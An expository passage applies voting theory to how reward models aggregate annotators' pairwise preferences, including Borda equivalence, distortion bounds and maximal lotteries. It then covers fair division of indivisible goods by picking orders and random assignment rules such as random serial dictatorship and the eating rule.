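No three rewards can match all three shares, so the procedure matches only each colour's average share and ranks red and blue in the wrong order.

Annotators can exploit this, as voters can under Borda's rule. If two of the three people who prefer blue answer as though red were their last choice, the counts become 6 for blue, 5 for red and 4 for green. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) mentions a proposed fitting method that is approximately strategy-proof.

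### Conditions for the equivalence

Siththaranjan and colleagues make three idealised assumptions: developers ask about every pair equally often, developers have unlimited answers, and every reply can have any reward.

Halpern and colleagues give a more general version, in which both replies in a question are independent random draws. The count is then the chance that a reply beats another random draw, so it depends on which replies the developers include. If red and blue are equally likely draws, blue overtakes red once green makes up less than a fifth of all draws, so adding many paraphrases of green would help red. Language models often produce such near-copies, and Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies with many close neighbours. The remedy requires developers to decide how to measure closeness.

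A real reward model cannot set each reply's reward independently, because it has to score replies that nobody has compared. It computes rewards from features that replies share, so a change that improves the fit for one pair affects other pairs. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that the fitted model can then give reply x a higher reward than reply y even if every annotator prefers y.

Many developers also replace the individual answers on each pair with the majority's answer before fitting. The rewards then follow Copeland's rule instead of Borda's, and blue wins.

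### Do the rewards track welfare?

As in the earlier election with five voters, the rankings in the colour example are the same whether the three people in the majority value red at 0.9, in which case red has the highest welfare, or at 0.1, in which case blue does. Noisy answers can distinguish the two cases. If the other two people value red at 1 and blue at 0, and β is 4.6, blue wins 37% of its comparisons with red in the first case and 59% in the second.

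Pooled answers still hide how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants, most of them well off. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The rewards then steer the assistant away from the subject, which slightly helps the majority and badly harms the poorer students. Borda counts ignore intensity, so they give little weight to extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous. They prove that, except for some unusual distributions, rewards do follow average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent draws from the same distribution for every reply.

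Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by its distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the one that training achieves. Every utility lies between 0 and 1, and everyone has the same β. Their main tool is an inequality. Write U(x) for the average utility of x. With β = 4.6,

(share who choose x over y) − 1/2 ≤ 1.15 U(x) − 0.49 U(y).

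If a person likes x at least as much as y, their chance of choosing x exceeds 1/2 by at most 1.15 times the difference in utility, because the curve's steepest slope is β/4, or 1.15. If they like y better by d, their chance of choosing y exceeds 1/2 by at least 0.49d, because the curve flattens as it rises and reaches 0.99 at d = 1. In both cases, their chance of choosing x exceeds 1/2 by at most 1.15 times their utility for x minus 0.49 times their utility for y. Averaging over people preserves this bound, so if x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, then y's average utility is at most 1.15/0.49, or 2.34, times that of x.

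No method can guarantee a ratio better than 2.34 if each person answers one question. Suppose 19% of people value a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 81% value a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. Comparisons between a and another option split evenly, because the minority's near-certain answers balance the majority's slight leanings. All other comparisons also split evenly, so the pooled answers don't distinguish a from the other options. Yet a's average utility is 2.3 times that of any other option, and smaller values than 0.1 bring the ratio up to 2.34. Less consistent answers would lower this limit, because the relevant part of the curve is then almost straight. At β = 1 the limit is 1.08, although developers would need many more answers to measure such small differences.

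### Voting with noisy choices

Borda's rule had infinite distortion in the earlier election, where 900 voters all ranked b second but might have valued it at 0. If rankings are noisy, 900 voters who value b and eight other options at 0 would almost never all rank b second, because each is no more likely to put b there than any of the other eight.

Gölz and colleagues proved that with noisy comparisons, Borda's distortion is at most 5.5 when β = 4.6. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, lowered the bound to 4.7 and proved that it also holds for Copeland's rule. Their bound doesn't depend on the number of options. For large β it is close to β, and neither rule can guarantee much less.

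Rules that rely mainly on first choices do worse. Suppose that everyone values a at 1 and 999 other options at 0. Each of the others has a small chance of being ranked first by mistake, and these chances add up, so a tops only 9% of the ballots at β = 4.6. Electing the favourite on a random ballot therefore has a distortion of 11 here, which grows in proportion to the number of options. Under Borda's rule a wins easily, because it beats each rival 99% of the time. Plurality Veto does well in the distance model, but its distortion here also grows without limit as the number of options grows. These results favour pairwise methods for language models, which can produce an enormous number of different replies.

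### When training goes badly wrong

Training has two difficulties that elections do not. One is that the language model must stay close to its original behaviour, so it may be unable to give the best reply. Gölz and colleagues give an example with three replies and β = 4.6. In it, 96% of people value c at 1, a at 0.22 and b at 0, while the other 4% value b at 1 and the other two replies at 0. Nearly every comparison the developers ask for includes c. Against c, b wins 4.9% of the time and a wins 4.6%, so b gets a higher reward than a. People would choose a over b 70% of the time, but the developers rarely ask them to compare the two. If the original model almost never produces c, training can only shift it between a and b. It shifts towards b, whose average utility is less than a fifth of a's. This kind of loss can grow exponentially with β.

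The other difficulty is that developers choose which pairs to compare. Gölz and colleagues describe a chain of options in which each one beats the one before, although average utility keeps falling. There are three equally large groups of people. Each new option is worth nothing to the group that liked the previous one most, and gives each of the other two groups slightly less than half of what that group lost. For β = 4.6 the chain begins like this:

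| Option | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Wins against the previous option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 | |
| 2 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.326 | 50.7% |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.308 | 51.9% |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.270 | 54.3% |

Two moderate gains add more votes than one large loss takes away, because the logistic curve flattens at large differences. If developers compare almost only neighbouring options, the fitted rewards rise along the chain and the last option gets the highest. The average utilities fall towards 0 as the chain gets longer, so the distortion has no limit, whatever β is. Comparing every pair equally often would keep the distortion below 4.7.

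In practice, some options are compared more often than others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that developers often choose new comparisons based on earlier answers. Chatbot Arena, which publicly ranks language models by people's votes between two anonymous replies, uses the same fitting method and shows new and highly ranked models more often. Gölz and colleagues find this concerning but do not show that the ranking is wrong.

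### Replacing the rewards, or keeping them

Gölz and colleagues favour a method that needs no rewards and draws replies from a maximal lottery. This is a stable lottery with k = 1, so a reply drawn from it wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons with any other reply. By the inequality above, the best reply has at most 2.34 times the lottery's average utility, so maximal lotteries achieve the lowest possible distortion. Nash learning from human feedback approximates this lottery by training a language model against versions of itself. Its guarantee is relative to the best model that is equally close to the original, and it holds for any choice of pairs and any original model.

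Maura-Rivero and colleagues defend maximal lotteries on other grounds. In the colour example, the lottery always picks blue, whether or not green is on the list. If three people's rankings form a cycle, so that each colour loses to another by two votes to one, the lottery gives each colour a one-third chance. With fitted rewards, the top-scoring colour would depend on small accidents in the data.

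Developers can also keep a reward model but record disagreement among annotators in it. Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a range of rewards for each reply instead of one number. They tested this on a data set in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. For prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one 25% of the time. Scoring each reply by the bottom of its range cut this to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

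Asking each person two questions instead of one would help as well. An even split may mean that everyone is indifferent or that two camps strongly disagree. If we ask each person the same question twice and their mistakes are independent, indifferent people repeat their answer half the time, while people in strongly opposed camps repeat it 98% of the time. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how preferences are distributed in the population.

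There is still a good case for Borda-like averaging, because it favours replies that are acceptable to many people over replies that a narrow majority loves and others hate. Red, for example, is nobody's last choice, while blue is the last choice of two people in five. Critics answer that this rewards blandness. Borda's guarantee is also within a factor of two of the best possible, and it does not require a model to answer at random. One weakness of maximal lotteries is that adding near-copies of a reply can change them, although adding exact copies cannot.

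Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab from the original paper, show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the replies people compare and the replies the original model tends to produce, as with c in the example. If the two match and developers cap extreme rewards, the distortion of ordinary training is within a constant factor of the best possible. In a representative case with a mismatch, distortion grows roughly in proportion to β times the logarithm of the largest ratio between how often a reply appears in the comparisons and how often the model produces it. Developers can limit the mismatch by collecting comparisons on replies drawn from the model they are about to train.

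## Dividing goods by taking turns, with Borda or lexicographic points

An election has one outcome for everybody, but when people divide goods, each of them may receive several items. A ranking of single items doesn't always show which bundle of items a person prefers. Suppose two heirs, Alice and Bob, must divide their mother's belongings without selling anything or paying each other. They could rank every possible bundle, but Bouveret, Endriss and Lang point out in *Fair Division under Ordinal Preferences* that 20 items make more than a million bundles.

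The heirs can avoid this by taking turns. In the picking order ABBA, for example, Alice picks one item, Bob picks two and Alice gets the last one. Neither heir has to report anything, and at each turn the picker only needs to know which remaining item they like best. In *A General Elicitation-Free Protocol for Allocating Indivisible Goods* (2011), Bouveret and Lang asked which order an authority should choose if it knows nothing about people's preferences.

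### Turning ranks into values

Bouveret and Lang assume that a bundle is worth the sum of its items' values, and that the same function turns ranks into values for everyone. Borda made a similar assumption when he gave each rank the same points on every ballot. If there are m items, a person's k-th choice is worth m − k + 1 under Borda points and 2^(m−k) under lexicographic points. With four items, the values are 4, 3, 2 and 1 under Borda points, and 8, 4, 2 and 1 under lexicographic points.

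The authority also needs an assumption about how similar people's rankings are. This table gives Alice's and Bob's expected values under four picking orders, with Alice's value listed first. For the last two columns, we assume that each heir is equally likely to have any ranking, regardless of the other's ranking.

| Order | Same ranking, Borda | Same ranking, lexicographic | Independent rankings, Borda | Independent rankings, lexicographic |
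|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABAB | 6, 4 | 10, 5 | 6.67, 5.63 | 11.33, 9.13 |
| ABBA | 5, 5 | 9, 6 | 6, 6.25 | 10.33, 10 |
| AABB | 7, 3 | 12, 3 | 7, 5 | 12, 7.5 |
| ABBB | 4, 6 | 8, 7 | 4, 7.5 | 8, 11.25 |

If both heirs rank the items a, b, c, d, the order ABBA gives Alice a and d, and Bob b and c. Each gets 5 Borda points, but Alice gets 9 lexicographic points and Bob gets 6. Under ABBB, Alice gets only a, so she has 4 Borda points to Bob's 6, and 8 lexicographic points to his 7. The fairer order is therefore ABBA under Borda points but ABBB under lexicographic points.

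These two orders differ only in who gets d. Giving Alice d makes the shares more equal if a is worth less than b and c together, and less equal if a is worth more. Under Borda points, a is worth 4 and b and c together are worth 5, while under lexicographic points a is worth 8 and b and c together are worth 6. With independent rankings, ABBA is the most equal of the four orders under both kinds of points, so the choice of points matters most when people want the same things.

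If Alice and Bob rank eight items alike, the "snake" order ABBAABBA gives each of them 18 Borda points. So does ABBABAAB, in which the second half repeats the first with Alice and Bob swapped. If the items are worth the squares of their Borda points (64, 49, 36 and so on), ABBABAAB still divides the value equally, at 102 each, but the snake gives Alice 106 and Bob 98.

Chernulich and Yenmez (2026), in *Who Picks First?*, nevertheless prefer the snake, because under ABBABAAB Alice gets a worse item than Bob in both the second and the third round. They require that among people with equally many items, whoever is ahead in one round falls behind in the next. They also mention a fantasy football contest that repeats the second round's order in the third. The organisers introduced this rule when the first pick was a dominant advantage, so the rule was fitted to a particular set of values.

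### The order with the highest expected total

Bouveret and Lang found in simulations with up to 12 items that when two people take turns picking, strict alternation (ABAB and so on) gives the highest expected total of Borda points if their rankings are independent. *A Social Welfare Optimal Sequential Allocation Procedure* (Kalinowski, Narodytska and Walsh, 2013) proves this for any number of items.

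They calculate expected values backwards from the last pick. Suppose p items remain and it is Alice's turn. She takes her favourite, so she expects p points plus what she would get from a division of p − 1 items. From Bob's point of view, she has removed a random item. An item that he ranks q-th from the bottom among those left is worth q + 1 points to him if Alice's item ranked below it, which has probability q/p, and q points otherwise. Its average value is q(p + 1)/p, so Bob expects (p + 1)/p times what he would get from a division of p − 1 items.

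The calculation for ABAB starts from the last pick, which is worth 1 to Bob. With two items left, Alice picks and gets 2, and Bob's value rises to 1 × 3/2 = 1.5. With three left, Bob picks and has 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, while Alice has 2 × 4/3 = 2.67. With all four items, Alice picks and has 4 + 2.67 = 6.67, and Bob has 4.5 × 5/4 = 5.63.

The calculation also suggests why alternation does well. Each pick adds p points to the total, plus a bonus of 1/p of what the waiting person will get from the remaining items. The bonus is larger when the waiting person will get more, which is a reason to let them pick next. The full proof is harder, because an order with a larger bonus now may have a lower total later.

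Strict alternation also comes close to the best possible total on average. With four items, its expected total is 12.29 points. An organiser who knew both rankings could average 12.5 by giving each item to whoever ranks it higher, while handing out the items at random would average 10. For p items, the expected gap between alternation and the best total is less than p/6 points, a negligible share of the total when p is large. The loss can be larger for particular rankings, but according to *Welfare of Sequential Allocation Mechanisms for Indivisible Goods* (2015), the best total under Borda points is never more than twice the total from alternation.

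A division with a high total can still be unfair. Strict alternation favours the person who picks first, whereas ABBA makes the two heirs' expected values nearly equal and lowers their total by only 0.04 points. Kalinowski and colleagues describe two rankings of six items for which alternation yields 23 points and the highest possible total is 25, but reaching 25 requires giving one person at least four of the items.

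*A Parallel Elicitation-Free Protocol for Allocating Indivisible Goods* (Huang, Lou and Wen, 2014) describes a way to take turns without choosing who goes first. In each round, everyone names their favourite remaining item at the same time, and people who name the same item draw lots for it. With two people, the expected total equals that of the best picking order in every case computed in the paper, under both kinds of points. With more people it is slightly higher, for example 30.4 Borda points against 29.6 for four people and six items. But the outcome depends more on luck. If two people rank four items alike, lots decide every item, and there is a one in eight chance that one of them gets nothing.

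### Picking several items in a row

Under ABBA and ABAB, people can gain by not picking their favourite. Suppose Alice ranks a, b, c, d and knows that Bob ranks b, c, d, a. If she starts with a under ABBA, Bob takes b and c, and she gets d. If she starts with b, Bob takes c and d, and she still gets a. She prefers a and b to a and d for any item values that fit her ranking. *Welfare of Sequential Allocation Mechanisms for Indivisible Goods* reports that under strict alternation with Borda points, strategic picking by two people reduces their total points by at most 33%.

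Nobody can gain in this way if each person picks all their items in a row, as in AABB and ABBB. Bouveret, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *Thou Shalt not Pick all Items if Thou are First*, explain that under mild conditions no other rules are strategy-proof. The designer can then decide only how many items each person takes, and can compensate people for picking late by letting them take more.

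In three of the table's four columns, the worse-off heir expects more from ABBB than from AABB. The exception is Borda points with independent rankings, where that heir gets an expected 5 from AABB and 4 from ABBB. Bouveret, Gilbert and colleagues found an efficient way to compute the best number of picks for each person in larger groups. With three people, seven items, Borda points and independent rankings, the highest expected total comes from letting them pick three, two and two items, which gives them expected values of 18, 11.2 and 8. If they pick two, two and three items instead, they expect 13, 12 and 12, and the total falls only from 37.2 to 37. With lexicographic points and many items, the fairest choice is to let the last person take almost everything, because the others get most of the value they could hope for from their first few picks.

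To measure how value depends on rank, the same researchers showed each of 54 people 12 ice-cream flavours, drawn at random from 62, and asked them to value each flavour from 0 to 100, giving their favourite 100. The average values by rank were 91, 77, 68, 57, 49, 41, 34, 26, 21, 17, 10 and 5. (The first is below 100 because some participants ignored the instruction.) These averages are much closer to Borda points than to lexicographic points, which halve at each rank. The gaps between ranks do shrink, averaging about 10 points from first to sixth place and about 6 from seventh to twelfth. Averages hide differences between people, though, and a scale from 0 to 100 may encourage people to spread their answers evenly.

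Bouveret, Gilbert and colleagues also estimated how similar the participants' tastes were, on a scale from 0 for unrelated rankings to 1 for identical ones, and got 0.74. This is weak evidence that tastes are alike. On average only about two participants saw any given pair of flavours, and a pair seen by only one person always counts as complete agreement, so even people with unrelated tastes would score about 0.65.

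### Fair under every consistent utility function

We can ask what follows from the rankings alone, without guessing one function. Assume again that a share is worth the sum of its items' values. A division is necessarily envy-free if, under every set of utilities consistent with the rankings, nobody prefers another person's share. It is possibly envy-free if this holds for at least one such set.

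Suppose that Alice ranks a, b, c, d and holds a and c, while Bob ranks b, a, d, c and holds b and d. Alice prefers a to b and c to d, so she values a and c together more than b and d, whatever her exact utilities. Bob prefers b to a and d to c, so he prefers his own share too. The division is therefore necessarily envy-free.

This comparison works like stochastic dominance between lotteries. A bundle is at least as good as another under every consistent utility function if and only if, for every k, it contains at least as many of the person's top k items. For two people, Bouveret, Endriss and Lang derive a test from this, which requires each person to hold their top item, at least two of their top three, at least three of their top five, and so on. Alice and Bob each hold their favourite and two of their top three.

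Many rankings allow no necessarily envy-free division. With two people, both must receive the same number of items, since someone who values all items almost equally would envy a larger share. Each must also receive their favourite, since it may be worth more to them than everything else together. Two heirs with four items can achieve such a division exactly when they have different favourites and different last choices, which happens 58% of the time if their rankings are independent. With many people, deciding whether such a division exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

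Possible envy-freeness is usually easy to achieve, but it rules out little. Suppose both heirs rank six items in the same order, and Alice gets the first, second and last, while Bob gets the third, fourth and fifth. This division is possibly envy-free, because Bob might value the first five items almost equally and the last one at almost nothing. He would then see three good items in his share and two in hers.

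We can also allow limited envy. A division is envy-free up to one item if anyone's envy of another person would disappear once we removed a suitable item from the other's share. If each person picks once per round, in any order, the division has this property under all utilities consistent with the rankings. Bob likes his pick in each round at least as much as Alice's pick in the next, so if we removed her first pick, he would not envy her.

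When the items don't divide evenly, Chernulich and Yenmez also want people who get fewer items to pick first in every round, as compensation. In their example, Alice, Bob and Carol share tickets to seven games, which all three rank in the same order, from 1 to 7. Carol gets three tickets and the others two each. The picking order is Alice, Bob, Carol, then Bob, Alice, Carol, then Carol again, so Alice gets games 1 and 5, Bob gets 2 and 4, and Carol gets 3, 6 and 7. If we remove Carol's worst ticket, Alice and Bob each prefer their own two tickets to her other two, for any values consistent with their ranking.

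The compensation can be too generous. Under Borda points, Alice and Bob have 10 each and Carol has 8. If two fans share 19 games in this way, the fan with nine games has 99 points and the fan with ten has 91, while a snake order would give each of them 95. Chernulich and Yenmez accept this because nobody is entitled to the extra ticket and because their guarantee also covers people who value that ticket almost as much as any other.

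Dividing the picks into rounds also gives people a reason to misreport. Chernulich and Yenmez prove that if at least two people receive more than one item, no picking order can guarantee envy-freeness up to one item and be strategy-proof. They add that students substantially manipulated Harvard Business School's course draft, which worked in rounds, causing real welfare losses.

### Steps that shrink down the ranking

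Suppose that both heirs rank four items a, b, c, d, and Alice gets a and d while Bob gets b and c. Alice has one of her top one but only one of her top three, so she may envy Bob. Whether she does depends on one comparison. Her share is worth at least as much to her as Bob's if

u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d),

which means that the step from first to second place is at least as large as the step from third to fourth. The ranking doesn't show whether this is true. But if the steps never grow as we go down the ranking, Alice can't envy Bob.

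Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aziz study this assumption, which they call diminishing differences, in *Fair Allocation with Diminishing Differences* (2017). Borda points satisfy it because all their steps are equal, and lexicographic points satisfy it because each step is half the previous one. They call a division necessarily fair under diminishing differences if it is fair for every set of utilities that fits the rankings and satisfies the assumption. The assumption covers Borda points, lexicographic points and everything in between, but it excludes someone who likes their top three items almost equally and the fourth much less.

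One way to compare two bundles is to add up their Borda points from the top. A bundle passes against another if it contains at least as many items and, for every k, its best k items have at least as many points as the other's best k. With eight items, worth 8 down to 1, the bundle {8, 5} passes against {7, 6}, because 8 is more than 7 and both bundles total 13 points. The bundle {8, 4, 2} fails against {7, 6} even though it has more points in total, because its best two items have 12 points against 13. If the items are worth the squares of their points, {8, 4, 2} is worth less than {7, 6}, by 84 to 85.

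This is because a bundle that passes this test gets ahead by some steps near the top of the ranking before it falls behind by any lower down. If the steps never get larger further down the ranking, the earlier gains outweigh the later losses.

Segal-Halevi and colleagues count a division as fair if it is proportional, meaning that each of n people values their own share at no less than 1/n of everything. For two people this is the same as envy-freeness. They prove that a division that is necessarily proportional under diminishing differences exists exactly when the number of items is a multiple of n and everyone has a different favourite. Everyone must get their favourite because it may be worth almost everything, and everyone must get the same number of items because all items may be worth almost the same. When both conditions hold, a snake order always finds such a division.

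For example, suppose Alice ranks a, b, c, d and Bob ranks c, b, a, d. No division is necessarily envy-free, because whoever gets d gets only one of their top three items. Under ABBA, Alice gets a and d, and Bob gets c and b. Bob has his two favourites, and Alice doesn't envy him if the utility gaps between her consecutive items never grow as she goes down her ranking. With four items and independent rankings, a division that is envy-free whenever both people's gaps follow this pattern exists 75% of the time. Without the assumption about gaps, the figure is 58%.

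Segal-Halevi and colleagues also simulated two people with partly similar tastes. They gave each item a random market value between 1 and 2 and added random noise for each person, with 4 to 16 items and 1,000 trials for each setting. Divisions that are fair under diminishing differences existed 20% to 40% more often than necessarily fair ones. Both people had diminishing differences in only about one in 36 trials with four items, and even less often with more items. Yet with enough items or noise, the snake order's division was almost always proportional by their actual values. Perhaps the assumption matters less than the procedure, which gives each person their favourite and spreads the other picks evenly.

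These results help only if people have different favourites. If both heirs put the house first, no division is guaranteed to be fair to both, because the one without the house may value it more than everything else combined.

With three or more people, proportionality no longer rules out envy. Segal-Halevi and colleagues give an example with three people and six items in which everyone has a different favourite, but in every division somebody might envy another person, even under diminishing differences. They also consider chores, where people probably care most about avoiding the worst one, so the differences between consecutive chores should grow down the ranking. Their existence theorem has no direct counterpart for chores.

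### When one item outweighs all lower ones

A ranking of items settles every comparison between bundles if a person's preferences are lexicographic. Such a person prefers the bundle that contains their favourite item or, if both or neither contain it, the one that contains their second favourite, and so on. With four items, lexicographic points of 8, 4, 2 and 1 put the 16 possible bundles in the same order, because each item is worth more than all lower-ranked items combined. The totals run from 0 to 15, with no ties.

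Hosseini, Sikdar and colleagues (2020), in *Fair and Efficient Allocations under Lexicographic Preferences*, use lexicographic preferences to achieve envy-freeness up to any item, meaning that nobody would envy another person's share after any one item was removed from it, even the least valuable. When they wrote, nobody knew whether such a division always exists for people whose item values add up. Even when it exists, it can conflict with Pareto efficiency if some items are worth nothing to some people. For two such people and at least five items, no strategy-proof rule that hands out everything can guarantee even envy-freeness up to one item, which requires only that removing some item from the envied share would end the envy.

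Lexicographic preferences remove all of these obstacles. Since no two people hold the same item, Alice envies Bob exactly when he holds the item she ranks highest among all of theirs. If he also holds a second item, she will still envy him after we remove it. A division is therefore envy-free up to any item exactly when every envied person holds only one item.

Hosseini and colleagues use this in a simple procedure. Everyone first picks one item in turn. The people whom nobody envies then share the remaining items in any picking order. The last picker is always one of them, because everyone else preferred their own pick to the item left at the end of the first round. The result is Pareto efficient and envy-free up to any item, and the procedure can produce every division with both properties.

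Requiring truthfulness leaves fewer rules to choose from. If everyone but the last person picks one item, and the last person takes the rest, nobody's picks are separated by someone else's, so the procedure is strategy-proof. For two heirs and four items this is ABBB, the fairest order under lexicographic points when they rank the items alike. Hosseini and colleagues prove that no other strategy-proof rule is Pareto efficient and envy-free up to any item if it also meets two conditions: renaming the items only renames them in the outcome, and nobody can change another person's share without changing their own.

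Stronger kinds of efficiency can still conflict with fairness and truthfulness. Suppose we give each item to whoever ranks it highest. Two people rank the items in the order g1, g2, g3 and so on, and a third uses the same order but puts g1 last. The third person then gets everything except g1, and one of the first two gets nothing. That person could get g3 by falsely naming it as their favourite.

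There is little evidence that people have lexicographic preferences over bundles. Hosseini and colleagues give the example of an heir who prefers any share with the house to any share without it, perhaps for sentimental reasons, and then any share with the car. They also cite work in psychology, machine learning and social choice that models people's decisions with lexicographic preferences, and mention judging job candidates and products by their features. But someone who compares job candidates by experience first and education second isn't adding up separate items, and may well prefer nine good paintings to the single best one. Segal-Halevi and colleagues cite reports that doctors care most about getting one of their top choices of internship. That supports the assumption that differences in value between adjacent ranks get smaller further down the ranking, but not the much stronger claim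 that the first choice outweighs all the others together.

For two heirs the assumption can be weaker. If both rank the items alike, ABBB is envy-free up to any item as long as Alice values a at least as much as b and c together. ABBB also becomes as equal as ABBA at this point. With more items, if Bob still takes everything after Alice's first pick, her item must be worth at least as much as all the others combined, except the last. A house may well meet this condition, but in the ice-cream experiment the favourite flavour scored 91 on average and the next ten together scored about 400.

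## Assigning one item to each person by lottery

When each person receives only one item, nobody has to compare bundles, so a person's ranking of the items shows which assignments they prefer. Colleges assign students to dormitories this way, and legislatures assign members to committees. In the simplest version there are n people and n items, everyone must get exactly one, and nobody may pay. People often want the same item, and an organiser who wants to treat them equally then has to use a lottery. But a ranking of the items doesn't always show which lottery a person prefers.

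### Picking in random order, or eating at equal speed

Random serial dictatorship, also called random priority, puts people in a random order. Each person in turn takes their favourite remaining item.

The probabilistic serial rule treats each item as a cake. Everyone starts eating their favourite at one cake per hour, and moves on to their favourite remaining cake when it runs out. After an hour each person has eaten one cake's worth, and the fraction of each cake they ate is their chance of getting that item.

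Suppose Alice ranks *a*, *b*, *c*, Bob ranks *a*, *c*, *b*, and Carol ranks *b*, *a*, *c*. Under random serial dictatorship, Alice gets *a* whenever she picks before Bob, and she gets *b* only if the order is Bob, Alice, Carol. Under the eating rule, Alice and Bob finish *a* in half an hour while Carol eats half of *b*. Alice then joins Carol, and they finish *b* in another quarter of an hour while Bob eats *c*. All three then share the rest of *c*.

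| | Random order: a | b | c | Eating: a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Bob | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Carol | 0 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

Under both rules, an honest person has at least a k/n chance of getting one of their top k items. In a random order, this is the chance of being among the first k pickers, who can always get one of their top k. In the eating rule, n people need at least k/n hours to finish k cakes, so an honest person eats from their top k for at least that long. Both rules therefore give an honest person a lottery that equals or stochastically dominates a randomly chosen item.

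Random serial dictatorship is strategy-proof, because a person's place in the order doesn't depend on their report, and at their turn they can do no better than take their favourite remaining item. The eating rule isn't strategy-proof, because Carol can gain by lying. If she starts with a instead of b, her favourite, she gets a 1/2 chance of b, 1/3 of a and 1/6 of c. Her chance of b falls from 3/4 to 1/2, but her chance of getting one of her top two rises from 3/4 to 5/6. On a scale with b at 1 and c at 0, she gains if a is worth more than 3/4 to her. The rule still meets a weaker standard, which is that no lie produces a lottery that dominates the honest one.

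The eating rule prevents envy, while a random order may not. With a random order, Alice prefers Carol's lottery to her own if she values b at more than 3/4. With the eating rule, Alice's own lottery is at least as good for her as anyone else's under every utility function consistent with her ranking. This is because, for every k, she eats only her top k cakes until they are gone, so nobody can get more of them than she does.

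The random order can also give everyone a worse lottery than necessary. Suppose that Alice and Bob rank a, b, c, d, while Carol and Dana rank b, a, d, c. If Alice and Bob come first in the order, one of them takes b, and if Carol and Dana come first, one of them takes a. All four would prefer to trade these chances. With a random order, Alice's chances of a, b, c and d are 5/12, 1/12, 5/12 and 1/12. With the eating rule, they are 1/2, 0, 1/2 and 0. The eating rule's lottery dominates the random order's for all four people. Yet every final assignment that the random order produces is Pareto efficient.

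An assignment of chances is ordinally efficient if no other assignment gives everyone a lottery at least as good in terms of dominance and someone a better one. The eating rule always produces an ordinally efficient assignment. If it didn't, some people could improve their lotteries by trading chances in a circle, each giving up some chance of one item for some chance of an item they like better. But under the eating rule, a person starts eating an item only after every item they like better has run out. Each item in the circle would therefore have run out before the next, and so before itself, which is impossible.

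Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001), in *A new solution to the random assignment problem*, proved that with four or more people, no rule based on rankings can be strategy-proof, ordinally efficient and fair in the minimal sense that people with the same ranking get the same lottery. Random serial dictatorship lacks only ordinal efficiency, and the eating rule lacks only strategy-proofness. Letting people pick in a fixed order satisfies both of these but gives people with the same ranking different items. *Probabilistic assignment of objects* shows that the eating rule is the only ordinally efficient and envy-free rule under which changing the lower part of a ranking does not affect anyone's chances of getting the items above it.

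### A market in chances

If everyone has the same ranking, both rules give each person an equal chance of every item. *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) gives an example in which another lottery is better for everybody. Three people all rank position a first, b second and c third. Two of them value the positions at 100, 10 and 0, and the third at 100, 80 and 0. With equal chances, their expected utilities are 36⅔, 36⅔ and 60. If the third person takes b and the other two toss a coin for a, they get 50, 50 and 80. Ordinal efficiency can't detect this improvement, because the improvement depends on how much the third person likes b.

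Hylland and Zeckhauser proposed finding such trades with an artificial market. Each person gets the same budget of tokens, which are worthless outside the market, and reports a utility for each position. The organiser sets a price for each position, and a 40% chance of a position costs 40% of its price. A computer then buys each person a lottery whose chances add up to 1, choosing the one with the highest expected utility that they can afford, and the cheapest if several tie. The organiser adjusts the prices until demand for each position equals supply.

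In the example, if each person has a budget of one token, prices of 2 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c clear the market. The first two people each spend their token on a half chance of a and take c, which is free, for the other half. The third could do the same and get a utility of 50, but instead buys b for certain and gets 80. At these prices, people buy b if they value it at more than 50 and gamble on a if they value it at less.

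Everyone has the same budget and could have bought anybody else's lottery, so nobody envies another person's lottery before the draw. The outcome is also Pareto efficient in expected utility. If a different set of lotteries made someone better off, that person's new lottery would cost more than their budget. Because the total cost of all the chances is fixed, somebody else's new lottery would cost less than their old one. That person would be worse off, since otherwise the computer would have bought them the cheaper lottery.

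A larger example has 21 people and three positions, A, B and C, with seven places each. Six people rank A first, B second and C third, and they value B at 86, 71, 57, 43, 29 and 14 out of 100, respectively. The market gives the person who values B at 86 a 7/8 chance of B, and gives each of the other five a 7/10 chance of A. The remaining probability for each of the six goes to C, the free position.

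The organiser can't draw each person's lottery separately, because two people might win the same place. Hylland and Zeckhauser's solution, related to earlier theorems by Garrett Birkhoff and von Neumann, uses a table of chances with a row for each person and a column for each place. It traces a closed path through entries above zero, alternating between moves along a row and along a column. It then raises every other entry on the path and lowers the rest by the same amount, until an entry reaches zero. A random draw decides which half goes up, with odds that leave every entry's expected value unchanged. Repeating this process gives each person a definite place. The eating rule also needs a step like this.

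### The same ranking with different intensities

*Combinatorial Algorithms for Matching Markets via Nash Bargaining* (Panageas, Tröbst and Vazirani, 2021) shows what rankings can miss, using an example from *One-Sided Matching Markets with Endowments* (Garg, Tröbst and Vazirani, 2020). Three kinds of goods make up 1%, 97% and 2% of the supply, and everyone ranks them in that order. For 1% of the people, the first kind is worth 1 and the second almost nothing. For the other 99%, the second kind is worth almost as much as the first. The third kind is worth nothing to anyone.

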